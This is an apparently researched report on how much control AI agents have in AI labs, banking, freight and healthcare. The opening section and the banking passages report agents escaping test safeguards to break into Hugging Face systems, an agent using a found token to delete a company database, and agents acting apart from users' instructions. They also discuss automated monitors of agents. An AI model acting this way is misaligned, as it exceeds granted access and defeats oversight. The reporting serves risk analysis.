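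Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report on KSL, says the figure was 1% in March, on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI.

The scale grades work by how much of it the AI does. According to a Korean-language summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, led 26% and did none fully autonomously. The "led" level therefore still allows human supervision and is not the same as operational control.

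The main weakness is that Anthropic's own models did the grading. PyTorchKR notes that outside verification would require companies to use a shared method, and a third party or another company's model to check the grading model. Deciding whether a model is collaborating or leading also takes judgement. Since over 90% of the work is at or above the collaborating level, a slightly more generous reading of "lead" could move a lot of it into the higher category. The rise since March is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

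METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to assess whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace.

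Outsiders can't fully check this work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. Those conclusions support the claim that AI is making a real difference to research at Anthropic, but they do not confirm the 26% figure, because research could speed up by the same amount if Claude led a larger or smaller share of it.

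The oversight figures come closer to measuring how much control agents have. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, Reuters reports. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week, according to PyTorchKR, so Anthropic relied on software to check almost everything its agents did.

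A low blocking rate is ambiguous, as is a human reviewer's low refusal rate. PyTorchKR says that to interpret it, outsiders would need to know how often the monitor catches known misbehaviour, and independent testers would have to try to get past the monitor. Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators verify such figures by giving them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

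Agents being tested in a lab can also cause harm outside it. According to PyTorchKR, a group of agents broke into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability.

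## What will banks and markets let an AI agent do with money?

Stock markets let computers buy and sell without a person approving each trade decades before AI agents existed, yet in the autumn of 2026 large US banks were shutting agents out of their customers' accounts. The main reason is that an agent can do more than a trading program. A trading program can only send orders, and a broker's computer checks each one against fixed limits before it reaches the exchange. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do anything the customer can do online, including emptying the account, and the bank may not know that an agent is logged in.

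Agents are gaining control of money first where someone can cap the loss in advance, such as in a separate trading account or on a virtual card with a monthly limit.

### The limits on every stock order

Brokers with direct access to US stock exchanges must follow the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. They must set limits on each customer's total exposure and on trading with their own capital, and block any order that would exceed these limits. They must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or that look like duplicates.

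Suppose a broker gives a customer a ceiling of $100,000. The customer's program orders $60,000 of shares and then another $50,000. Neither order is unusual, but the second would take the total to $110,000, so the broker's system refuses it.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the checks cover all orders, whether a trader or a computer enters them. If any electronic system helps execute a trade, the checks must be automatic too. The broker chooses the limits but must be able to justify them and keep exclusive control over them. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

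This arrangement suits AI agents because a broker can cap an agent's orders without understanding how the agent chose them. However, the caps mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent could still lose everything in a $10,000 account through a series of foolish trades that each pass every check.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule was already in force on August 1, 2012, when a faulty software update at the broker Knight Capital flooded the US stock market with unwanted orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had moved some code in its order-routing system in 2005, which broke an old, unused function still in the system. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and certain orders began to trigger the broken function. The router then couldn't detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

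In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. That is about 1,500 orders a second, far too many for anyone to approve. When Knight stopped the router, it held an unwanted net $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and had sold short a net $3.15 billion of 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

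Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that identified an error in the router. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and the staff didn't act on them.

Knight also had financial limits, but they couldn't stop orders that took the whole firm over its capital threshold, because Knight hadn't linked the account that received the trades to the automatic controls on the firm's total exposure. The SEC found that Knight's reviews had focused on whether existing controls worked as intended and had neglected risks such as a router malfunction. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

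The router was ordinary software following fixed instructions, so Knight's loss isn't evidence of how AI agents behave. It does explain why regulators want hard limits instead of a person watching a screen. It also suggests asking whether any agent that handles money can make an order or payment that bypasses the limit.

### Agents with their own trading accounts

Two US retail brokers opened trading to AI agents in spring 2026. Public.com was first, on March 31. Its customers set conditions and strategies, and the platform's own agents carry them out (AINews, *Public.com Launches AI Investing Agents, Bringing Agentic Trading to Retail Investors*).

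Robinhood (2026) followed on May 27 by letting customers connect agents from other companies. The customer opens a separate account, and the agent can spend only the money in it. The agent may place orders without the customer approving each one, so it has operational control. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

The separate account protects customers much better than the notifications, which arrive after the trade. Robinhood warns that an agent's strategies may "move quickly" and be hard to stop in real time. If a customer deposits $2,000, the agent can lose all of it but none of the customer's other investments.

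Few customers have used the feature for large sums. Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information, and some seemed to use them more for research than for trading. In October Robinhood reported over $250 million in agent accounts on an earnings call, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 published in translation as *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. Robinhood said growth was accelerating, and by October customers could use an agent inside its app without connecting an outside tool.

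Robinhood leaves liability with the customer. Its terms say it doesn't supervise, monitor or audit outside agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders their agents place. Software vendors do much the same, but their customers usually employ someone who can judge the risk. Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have pressed the SEC for its position on this kind of trading, citing investor protection and brokers' responsibilities, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

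At launch, Robinhood let agents trade only shares. It planned to add other products, including options, crypto and futures. The market access rule doesn't cover futures, which have a separate regulator, so agents that trade them will need limits from somewhere else.

### How an agent gets permission to pay

Robinhood's agents can also shop. The customer connects an agent to a virtual credit card with its own spending limit, and the agent can't see the main card number. A customer could tell it to buy a well-reviewed dog toy for no more than $30. That instruction is the agent's mandate, a record of what it may buy and on what terms. Customers can choose to approve every purchase or only those above a set amount, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money on*.

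The card networks are trying to make such permissions work at any shop. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that give an agent a token, which replaces the card number and works only for that agent and within limits the customer has set. The customer can cancel the token without replacing the card.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is mainly a way to prove what the customer wanted. If the customer is present, they approve the exact basket and price, and their device signs a record of both. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit. The shop and the card issuer can check the signature, and all parties can consult the record in a dispute.

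Supporters make a good case that these schemes will speed up delegation. Customers no longer need to share a password, and a card issuer can see that an agent is paying and how much it may spend. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) also suggests that digital identities for agents could address many of banks' concerns.

A signed mandate proves what the customer permitted, but not that the agent understood it. An agent might buy the wrong toy, or pay a fraudulent shop that has convincing fake reviews, and still stay within a $30 limit. Someone must then decide who bears the loss. This is manageable for small card purchases because shops give refunds and card issuers already handle disputes. A bank transfer is harder to reverse once the recipient has withdrawn the money, so agents will probably get cards well before they get unrestricted use of a current account.

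### Why banks shut outside agents out

Some customers have given an agent their bank login instead of waiting for a payment scheme. In October, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that major US banks have detected such agents inside customer accounts. Most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves, even if they are willing to let an agent do it. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them.

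Bankers object mainly that they often can't tell who is acting. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell one agent from another, or to tell whether a customer authorised an agent or it got in without permission. Some banks also reported agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

The evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources, and Mills gives no example of a customer losing money in this way. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". But a bank can't set a limit for an agent it can't identify, so the objection doesn't depend on how many agents have misbehaved.

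Most banks have accepted or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. Budgeting apps already have it. Read-only access gives the agent no operational control, but several executives told Mills they would need to find a middle ground because customers will want to use agents.

A compromise is difficult because it isn't clear who would be responsible for an agent's unauthorised payments. US rules on electronic transfers limit how much a consumer can lose when someone takes money without permission. That limit generally doesn't apply if the consumer gave the login to the person who made the payment, unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. The rules were written for people and don't settle who bears the loss when an agent has the customer's password but ignores the customer's instructions,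 so both the bank and the customer have reason to fear that they would have to cover it.

### Tighter limits on banks' own agents

Some banks have also become more cautious about agents they built themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their safeguards during testing and gained access to systems at Hugging Face and other organisations. Several US banks then set up teams to examine their own systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (November 23, 2026).

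Reuters' sources described restrictions on three things in particular:

- **Access:** banks are separating agents from critical systems and keeping test environments apart from daily operations.
- **Credentials:** banks are giving agents fewer login rights and keeping passwords out of their reach.
- **Running time:** banks are limiting how long an agent can keep working.

Restricting credentials is a sensible response to failures like the one at PocketOS, where an agent found a token that let it delete the company's database. A time limit is cruder, since an agent can do a lot of damage in a minute, but it stops a small error from accumulating overnight.

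Some banks are also preparing backup plans in case they have to shut an agent down. Without such a plan, a manager may hesitate to stop an agent even when something looks wrong, for example if it handles thousands of payment queries a day and the staff who used to do that work have moved on.

One source told Reuters that the incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so the extent of the effect is unclear. The banks in the report are still using agents but restricting them, and an agent with narrow credentials may be easier to trust with a live task later. In the short term, though, the incident has widened the deployment overhang in banking, even though it happened at a technology company.

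The incident also exposed a gap in securities law, where many fraud cases depend on proving intent. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace that proof if an agent commits a financial crime with no person behind it.

### Holds, loans, ledgers and customer service

Moving money is only part of what banks and brokers do, and the risks of delegation differ from one job to the next.

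| Function | Who or what can act without case-by-case approval | Possible limit | Can a mistake be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Trading algorithms, and customers' agents at some brokers | Pre-trade checks and the money in the account | A later trade can close the position but not recover the loss |
| Card payments | Customers' agents, if the customer allows it | Spending cap on a virtual card | Often, through a refund or dispute |
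| Bank transfers | The customer; many banks block outside agents | Read-only access for agents | With difficulty once the money has gone |
| Fraud holds | Fraud-detection software | Length of the hold | Usually, by releasing the money |
| Credit decisions | Scoring models, for routine applications | The lender's approval criteria and loan size | A refusal more easily than a loan already paid out |
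| Reconciliation | Matching software, or an agent with permission to post corrections | Size of each correction | Usually, with a further ledger entry |
| Customer service | Software or an agent with permission to change accounts | Types of request and size of refunds | Depends on the request |

Fraud holds are a good candidate for more automation, because a bank can release a payment that it stopped by mistake but may never recover one that reached a thief. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, already lets them place temporary holds on withdrawals when they suspect that someone is exploiting a vulnerable client, according to ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. A wrong hold can still make someone miss a rent payment, so a person should review each hold quickly.

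Credit decisions are harder to give to an agent. Statistical models have scored loan applications for decades, but US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace or explain. A lender could avoid the problem by having an agent collect the documents and a conventional model or loan officer make the decision.

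Reconciliation means checking that two sets of records agree, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement. An agent that only reports mismatches has no operational control, but it gains some if it can post corrections. Most wrong entries are easy to reverse. The worse danger is that the agent will explain away a real discrepancy to make the books balance, which could hide a theft for months.

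In customer service, the amount of money involved can be a poor guide to the risk. An agent that wrongly refunds a $20 fee costs the bank $20. Changing the phone number on an account moves no money, but if a thief made the request, the bank may start sending security codes to the thief's phone.

Much of the industry had not got this far by late 2025. FINRA found that its member firms most often used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, neither of which changes an account.

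### Vendor reviews, missing guidance and old systems

A broker that buys an agent also has to vet the vendor. FINRA's list of effective practices includes checking how a vendor uses generative AI, keeping an inventory of the vendor's software with version numbers, and assessing any subcontractors that handle the firm's data. Vetting an agent's vendor is slow because the vendor may rent the underlying model from another company and switch to a new version after the review. Many buyers also lack a standard to apply, since few firms have clear policies on human oversight or on vendors' cybersecurity, according to Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*.

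FINRA applies its existing rules to AI as it does to any other technology. It suggests that firms consider where a person should approve an agent's actions and how to track what the agent does. In its report for 2027, FINRA calls for tighter controls on AI (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

US banks have less regulatory guidance for AI agents than for conventional models. On April 17, 2026, three US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, which banks had used to test and monitor the models behind decisions such as lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still applies to other kinds of AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model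 Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that reads the same loan application.

Banks remain responsible for controlling AI agents even though the guidance leaves them out, so the exclusion may not make agents easier to deploy. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, quotes a footnote in the guidance instructing banks to rely on their own risk management for tools it doesn't cover. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators left agents out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because they think agents need no governance.

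The omission probably slows cautious banks more than it helps bold ones. A risk committee can compare a scoring model with an established set of expectations, but for an agent it has to devise its own test and defend it later. But the new guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, so the lack of guidance for agents can't be the main thing holding them back. The regulators plan to ask banks how they use agents, which may lead to something more specific.

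Old core systems, which record balances and payments, are another obstacle. Many banks run them on decades-old software that processes some transactions in overnight batches, so an agent that needs an up-to-date balance may have to wait until morning or use yesterday's figure. Engineers are reluctant to change a system that every account depends on. An outside agent with a customer's password avoids these problems because it uses the same website as the customer, which helps explain how agents got into accounts before banks had agreed to let them in.

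## How far have freight, warehouses and delivery gone?

Logistics companies let AI agents handle a lot of paperwork but control very few vehicles. The biggest US freight broker lets agents price loads and book lorries, often with nobody approving the individual step, and it can cancel a bad booking. Hundreds of thousands of robots fetch stock in warehouses, but on sites their owners control, where the robots can be fenced off. Neither safeguard works for a 36-tonne lorry at motorway speed, and Aurora, a leading developer of driverless lorries, had only 25 operating in late July 2026.

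### Agents that price and book freight

A freight broker finds a carrier to move a customer's goods and keeps the difference between what the customer pays and what the carrier charges. The broker C.H. Robinson managed about 37 million shipments in 2025 and connects 75,000 customers with 450,000 carriers, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual filing with the US securities regulator.

C.H. Robinson's chief executive said in Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026) that an agent now answers every customer request for a price, in 31 seconds. Employees used to answer about 60% of requests and could take 20 minutes. The company's slides from May (C.H. Robinson, 2026) describe the process for emailed requests. Staff agree a pricing strategy for each customer, the agent calculates a price and emails it, and staff give feedback to refine the system. The company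 labels the last step "Human in the Loop", but nobody has to approve a quote before the customer receives it. The agent therefore has operational control over quotes, within the limits of the strategy.

C.H. Robinson (2026) reported in March that other agents process orders in 90 seconds, arrange pickup and delivery appointments across 42,000 locations, match loads with hauliers and handle invoices. In October the company added agents for global freight, which cut quoting times from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026).

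The boldest figure is for fourth-party logistics (4PL), in which customers hand over their whole shipping operation. C.H. Robinson's software autonomously handles 92% of these shipments, from creating the order to paying the carrier, according to Air Freight News' *C.H. Robinson unveils world’s first AI tech* (2026). The announcement doesn't define "autonomously" or give the number of shipments. The 4PL business is also a small part of the company, and its fees fall into a category that made up less than 9% of C.H. Robinson's gross profit from transport in 2025. Jordan Kass, who runs the 4PL division, said in FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step* that the main brokerage arm will get the same technology later.

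The evidence on quality also comes from the company, which compared truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026. It found that on-time pickups were 7% better on average when AI handled the orders and appointments. Simple shipments are probably easier to automate and to collect on time, so the agents may account for only part of the improvement.

Kass says the system will "heal itself when something breaks" before a person notices the problem. That appeals to a customer whose lorry is stuck at three in the morning. It also means that people who could learn from near misses may never hear about them unless somebody reads the logs.

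The company is more cautious about changing how a customer ships. The Lean AI Engineer, a tool it announced in June 2026, studies a customer's network and recommends improvements, but the customer decides whether to make them. It predicted that shipping once a week would cut one early user's loads by 17% across 20 locations and save over $1 million a year.

### How agents get round fragmented systems

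A logistics agent may have to work with warehouse software, fleet schedules, company accounts, customer portals and outside carriers. PYMNTS's 2025 report *Software Giants Sprint and Manufacturers Crawl Toward Agentic AI* calls each connection a "risky fault line" and puts logistics among the lagging sectors. US brokers deal with more than 780,000 hauliers (CCJ's *SCOTUS shocker*), and no single system covers them all.

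Connecting two companies' software used to mean agreeing on a data format, which was rarely worth the trouble for a haulier with three lorries. An agent built on a language model can read an emailed order without an agreed format. C.H. Robinson's agents for quotes and orders work from emails, so customers don't have to install anything.

This avoids the integration problem but doesn't solve it. Someone may email that 20 pallets are ready when they are not on the loading dock. C.H. Robinson also has its own platform for connecting customers and carriers, and 450 in-house engineers and data scientists to improve it. Few of its rivals could build the same thing.

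### Who answers for the choice of haulier

In December 2017 a lorry hit Shawn Montgomery on an Illinois highway, and his injuries included an amputation. He sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that arranged the shipment, for hiring Caribe Transport II, a haulier with only a "conditional" safety rating from the federal regulator. Two lower courts ruled that federal law barred the claim (FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Rules Freight Brokers Face State Negligent Hiring Claims*), but on May 14, 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed such claims. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advises brokers to set a reasonable policy for selecting hauliers and document how they vet them.

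Software can follow that advice well. An agent can check every haulier's safety rating for every load and keep a record, which a hurried dispatcher may not do. But if its instructions put too much weight on low prices and too little on safety, it will repeat the same careless choice thousands of times, and an injured person's lawyer can ask for the log. A broker could reduce this risk by excluding poorly rated hauliers with a fixed rule that the agent can't override.

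The ruling doesn't make brokers automatically liable for accidents, but it will probably change how they screen hauliers, according to *The Supreme Court Opened the Door to New Risks for Freight Brokers*, an article by the reinsurer Gen Re. Careful brokers may take some choices back from their AI agents until courts decide what counts as reasonable care.

Liability for damaged cargo is more settled. US hauliers generally have to pay for goods they lose or damage on interstate trips, up to any limit in the contract. Where C.H. Robinson has agreed to cover such a claim, it seeks reimbursement from the haulier. In its 4PL business, though, it often acts for the customer, and the haulier's contract is typically with the customer, so the software with the most freedom is often committing the customer's money.

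The US government licenses customs brokers, so although an AI agent can prepare a declaration, a licensed broker still has to supervise the work and answer for it.

### Robots on closed sites

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million warehouse robots across more than 300 sites, and that a new AI model for directing the fleet would cut the robots' travel time by 10%. Nobody approves each trip. Most of these robots do narrow jobs such as carrying shelves, so they are more like a conveyor controller than an agent that chooses its own steps.

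Warehouses avoid several bottlenecks that freight agents face. One company can own the building, the robots and the software, which makes integration much easier. It can also keep people out of the area where the robots move, or have the robots slow down and stop when someone enters.

The United States has no federal workplace standard specific to robots. Employers have general duties to protect workers from machinery, and they also use voluntary industry standards. The European Union's new machinery rules, due to apply from January 2027, are stricter about AI, requiring an outside body to assess machine-learning components that perform safety functions. A warehouse can avoid that requirement for an agent by letting it choose which shelf to fetch and using separate, conventional equipment to stop the robot if someone is in the way.

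General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a machine that isn't built for one task, but if the figure refers to single picks, a robot that handles 100 parts an hour will fail about four times an hour, and someone has to be nearby to correct the errors.

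Driverless lorries have also had an easier start on closed sites. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that by autumn 2025, Atlas Energy Solutions was running 10 lorries with Kodiak AI's driving software and nobody at the wheel. They carry sand to oil wells in West Texas, largely on private roads with little traffic.

### Driverless lorries on public roads

Aurora began commercial driverless trips on public roads in May 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth lorries, asked it to put an observer back in the cab, though no regulator had required one. To run without an observer, Aurora bought lorries from another manufacturer, International, and had an engineering company fit them with Aurora's system. The new model doesn't need anyone on board, although a roadside assistance specialist may sometimes ride along, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation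 autonomous trucks* (2026).

Aurora had 25 lorries operating in late July, but only a handful were the new model, its chief executive said in Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The company planned to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. Aurora (2026) reported 10 driverless routes across the southern United States. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), and Volvo plans to start driverless trips in early 2027. Paccar doesn't yet plan to remove drivers.

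Aurora's lorries had driven 440,000 miles autonomously by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). That is too few to show whether they are safer than human drivers. Large lorries in the United States are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles, so a human-driven fleet would very probably have had none over the same distance.

Responsibility is fairly simple for now because Aurora holds the operating licence, controls the vehicles and carries the insurance. From 2027 it wants to move customers to a subscription in which they buy and run the lorries themselves and pay over $0.85 a mile for the driving system (CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026)). Hirschbach Motor Lines intends to add 500 such lorries to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. After a crash, lawyers would then have to establish whether Hirschbach's maintenance or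 Aurora's software was at fault.

Small delivery drones have made far more trips. Zipline, which began by carrying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, passed two million deliveries in early 2026. A drone with a parcel can do much less damage than a loaded lorry, and aviation regulators already had procedures for certifying operators. In the United States, companies have still needed case-by-case waivers to fly drones out of their operator's sight, but in 2025 the aviation regulator proposed a general rule to replace them.

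### Who has to approve a driverless lorry

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own new vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The government doesn't inspect the design before sale, but it can test vehicles later, examine crash reports and order a recall. The long-standing standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and don't include a driving test for software. A company can therefore add a driving system to an ordinary lorry, with its steering wheel and pedals still in place, without the federal vehicle regulator's prior approval.

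European countries use type approval. The manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national authority, which has it tested and reviews the safety evidence before anyone can sell it. Approval in one EU country is valid in the others. The American system lets companies put their first vehicles on the road sooner and leaves more of the checking until after launch.

American hauliers must also follow federal operating rules, some of which assume that a person is on board. One requires a driver who stops at the roadside to put out warning triangles within ten minutes. A driverless lorry has nobody to do this, and Aurora and Kodiak said the problem had blocked commercial driverless freight, according to BriefTea's *US Clears Cab Beacons for Self-Driving Trucks*. In October 2026 the regulator granted a five-year exemption that allows flashing beacons on the cab instead. An association of owner-operators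 questioned whether the beacons are as safe as triangles (Garner-Bunch (2026), *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). The exemption also covers other companies that meet its conditions, but only for lorries that can drive themselves without a person ready to take over (Cruz (2026), *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*).

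US states decide whether driverless lorries may use their roads. Texas allows them, and a 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation before they run commercial vehicles with nobody on board. Much of the application consists of the company's own statements, for example that the vehicle can stop safely if its driving system fails. California kept heavy self-driving vehicles off its roads for years and began rewriting that rule in 2025. These differences matter to long-distance freight because a lorry crossing three states needs permission in all of them.

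The US Department of Transportation wants a more uniform system. Its September 2026 strategy includes plans for driverless-lorry regulations, freight corridors that cross state lines and federal safety standards, according to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). Until those plans become rules, companies must keep choosing routes partly by state law and asking for exemptions one at a time.

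### How one wrong forecast spreads

Suppose a chain of hardware shops sells 1,000 electric fans a week. It has an AI agent that reorders them and books the lorries. The agent aims to have four weeks' worth in stock or on the way, so its target is 4,000 fans. Each week it orders enough to get back to the target:

order = fans sold + change in the target

In a normal week the target doesn't change and the agent orders 1,000 fans. Then a heatwave arrives and the shops sell 3,000. A human buyer who knows the hot weather is ending would replace those 3,000. The agent assumes that people will now buy 3,000 fans every week, so it raises its target from 4,000 to 12,000. It orders 3,000 fans to replace those sold and another 8,000 to reach the new target. That makes 11,000, eleven times the usual order, when sales have only tripled.

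The supplier may have an agent that follows the same rule. It interprets the order as weekly demand of 11,000, raises its own target from 4,000 to 44,000 and orders parts for 51,000 fans. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. Real forecasting software smooths out a single odd week, so the swings are usually much smaller, and human buyers cause them too. Nike blamed faulty demand-planning software for about $100 million in lost sales in early 2001, after it ordered too many of some shoes and too few of others. Agents could spread such errors faster because they leave people less time to check whether 11,000 is a typing mistake.

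The error also affects transport. If a lorry holds 1,000 fans, the agent needs 11 lorries instead of three. It can email a broker whose own agent replies in half a minute and then fill the warehouse's unloading slots for days.

At $20 a fan, the order costs $220,000. If the chain has capped the agent's purchases at $100,000 a week, the system blocks the order and a buyer reviews it. A cap on each order would be weaker, because the agent could split the purchase into 11 orders of $20,000. Stockbrokers avoid the same problem by limiting a customer's running total. Even the weekly cap would let the agent buy 5,000 fans, which is 2,000 too many.

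The cap also has to apply before the agent commits to anything else. Eleven lorries at $1,500 each cost only $16,500, so if the agent books transport first, the lorries could arrive to collect fans that nobody has bought.

| Step | When the chain can still undo it | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| Order for fans | Before the supplier starts work | The chain pays a cancellation fee or takes the fans |
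| Lorry booking | Before the driver sets off | The haulier may charge for a wasted trip, and has turned down other work |
| Shipment by sea | Before the ship sails | The container keeps going, often for weeks |
| Customs declaration | Before the broker files it | The broker can often correct it, but the goods may be delayed |
| Supplier's order for parts | Only if the chain warns the supplier in time | The supplier is left with parts it doesn't need |

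A spending cap doesn't catch the opposite mistake, ordering too little. If the agent predicts from one cold week that fans won't sell, it orders none, passes every check and leaves the shelves empty when the heat returns. Running out of fans is a nuisance, but if a medical wholesaler's agent made the same mistake with insulin, patients could suffer. An alert whenever orders are far above or below normal would catch both errors.

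### Do thin margins put logistics ahead?

The case for logistics leading begins with its thin margins. C.H. Robinson had revenue of $16.2 billion in 2025, but after paying for transport and the produce it resells, it kept only about 17 cents of each dollar to cover wages and all its other costs. On a $1,000 load that leaves about $170, so saving $10 of clerical work makes a noticeable difference. Results are also easy to measure, such as whether a customer accepts a quote or a lorry arrives on time.

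One software executive expects the most likely jobs for agents to be demand planning, truckload scheduling, freight bill auditing and cost analysis, according to S&P Global (2025). The list is fairly cautious, because auditing a bill or analysing costs changes nothing in a live system unless the agent can also make or withhold payments.

Driverless lorries are a good reason to doubt that thin margins and measurable tasks are enough for early adoption. Miles, fuel and delivery times are easy to measure, and hauliers badly want lower costs. Yet the driverless-lorry company Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million. Thin margins can also slow adoption, since a small haulier has little to spend on new software and nobody to install it. This fits the US Census figures, which show that transport companies use AI less than average.

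The PYMNTS report's warning about integration is more than a year old, and C.H. Robinson's progress since then suggests that a large company can overcome much of the integration problem in paperwork, but not that most of the sector can. The claim that logistics will lead is therefore convincing for big brokers' quotes, orders and bookings, but weak for most hauliers and for vehicles. Small hauliers will be affected anyway, because a driver who owns one lorry and has never bought any AI may still depend on a broker's agents for the next load and its collection time.

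## What will hospitals and health regulators let an AI decide without a doctor?

Hospitals and insurers give AI the most freedom over paperwork, while regulators let it make only a few narrow medical decisions alone. In 2018 the US cleared an AI eye test that needs no doctor. In 2026 Utah began testing whether AI can renew prescriptions and treat acne, though through companies that deal directly with patients, not through hospitals. An agent that could order drugs on a ward would still need approval from the hospital's committees, the company that supplies its patient-record software and probably the medical device regulator.

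### Paperwork that can delay treatment

In a federal survey of US hospitals for 2024, about 60% of those with predictive AI used it for billing and about two thirds used it for scheduling. In 2016, Congress removed software for hospital administration from the legal definition of a medical device, so hospitals can start using a scheduling program without a regulator's approval.

Mistakes are usually easy to correct too. Some systems assign billing codes to simple visits, such as X-rays, and send the bill without a human coder checking it. These systems have operational control, but the hospital can correct and reissue a wrong bill.

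Administrative software can still harm patients, because it helps decide who gets care and when. US health systems picked patients for extra support using an algorithm that estimated how sick they were from their predicted medical costs. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier. Researchers reported in *Science* in 2019 that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those picked from about 18% to 47%.

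Many US insurers require approval before they will pay for a scan or an operation. A wrong approval only costs the insurer money, but if software wrongly refuses a scan for suspected cancer, the patient can lose valuable time. The patient's doctor can appeal, but even if the appeal succeeds three weeks later, the scan has been delayed by those three weeks.

Some rules therefore let software approve a request but not refuse one. Since 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any refusal on medical grounds. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, adopted a similar rule for a trial that began in six states in January 2026. In the trial, private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. But Medicare pays those companies a share of the savings from care it doesn't fund, which gives them a reason to refuse.

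A clinician may also sign off on a decision with little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process mostly covered cheap tests that patients had already received. The company's software was much simpler than an agent, but doctors could sign refusals prepared by an agent just as quickly.

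### Advice that a clinician can ignore

Many doctors use AI to listen to a consultation and draft the notes, which they then sign. Other tools suggest a diagnosis or warn that a patient is getting worse. None of these has operational control as long as a clinician decides what to do.

The quality of the advice varies a lot. University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on more than 38,000 hospital stays. They reported in 2021 that the system missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Its maker, Epic, later overhauled it.

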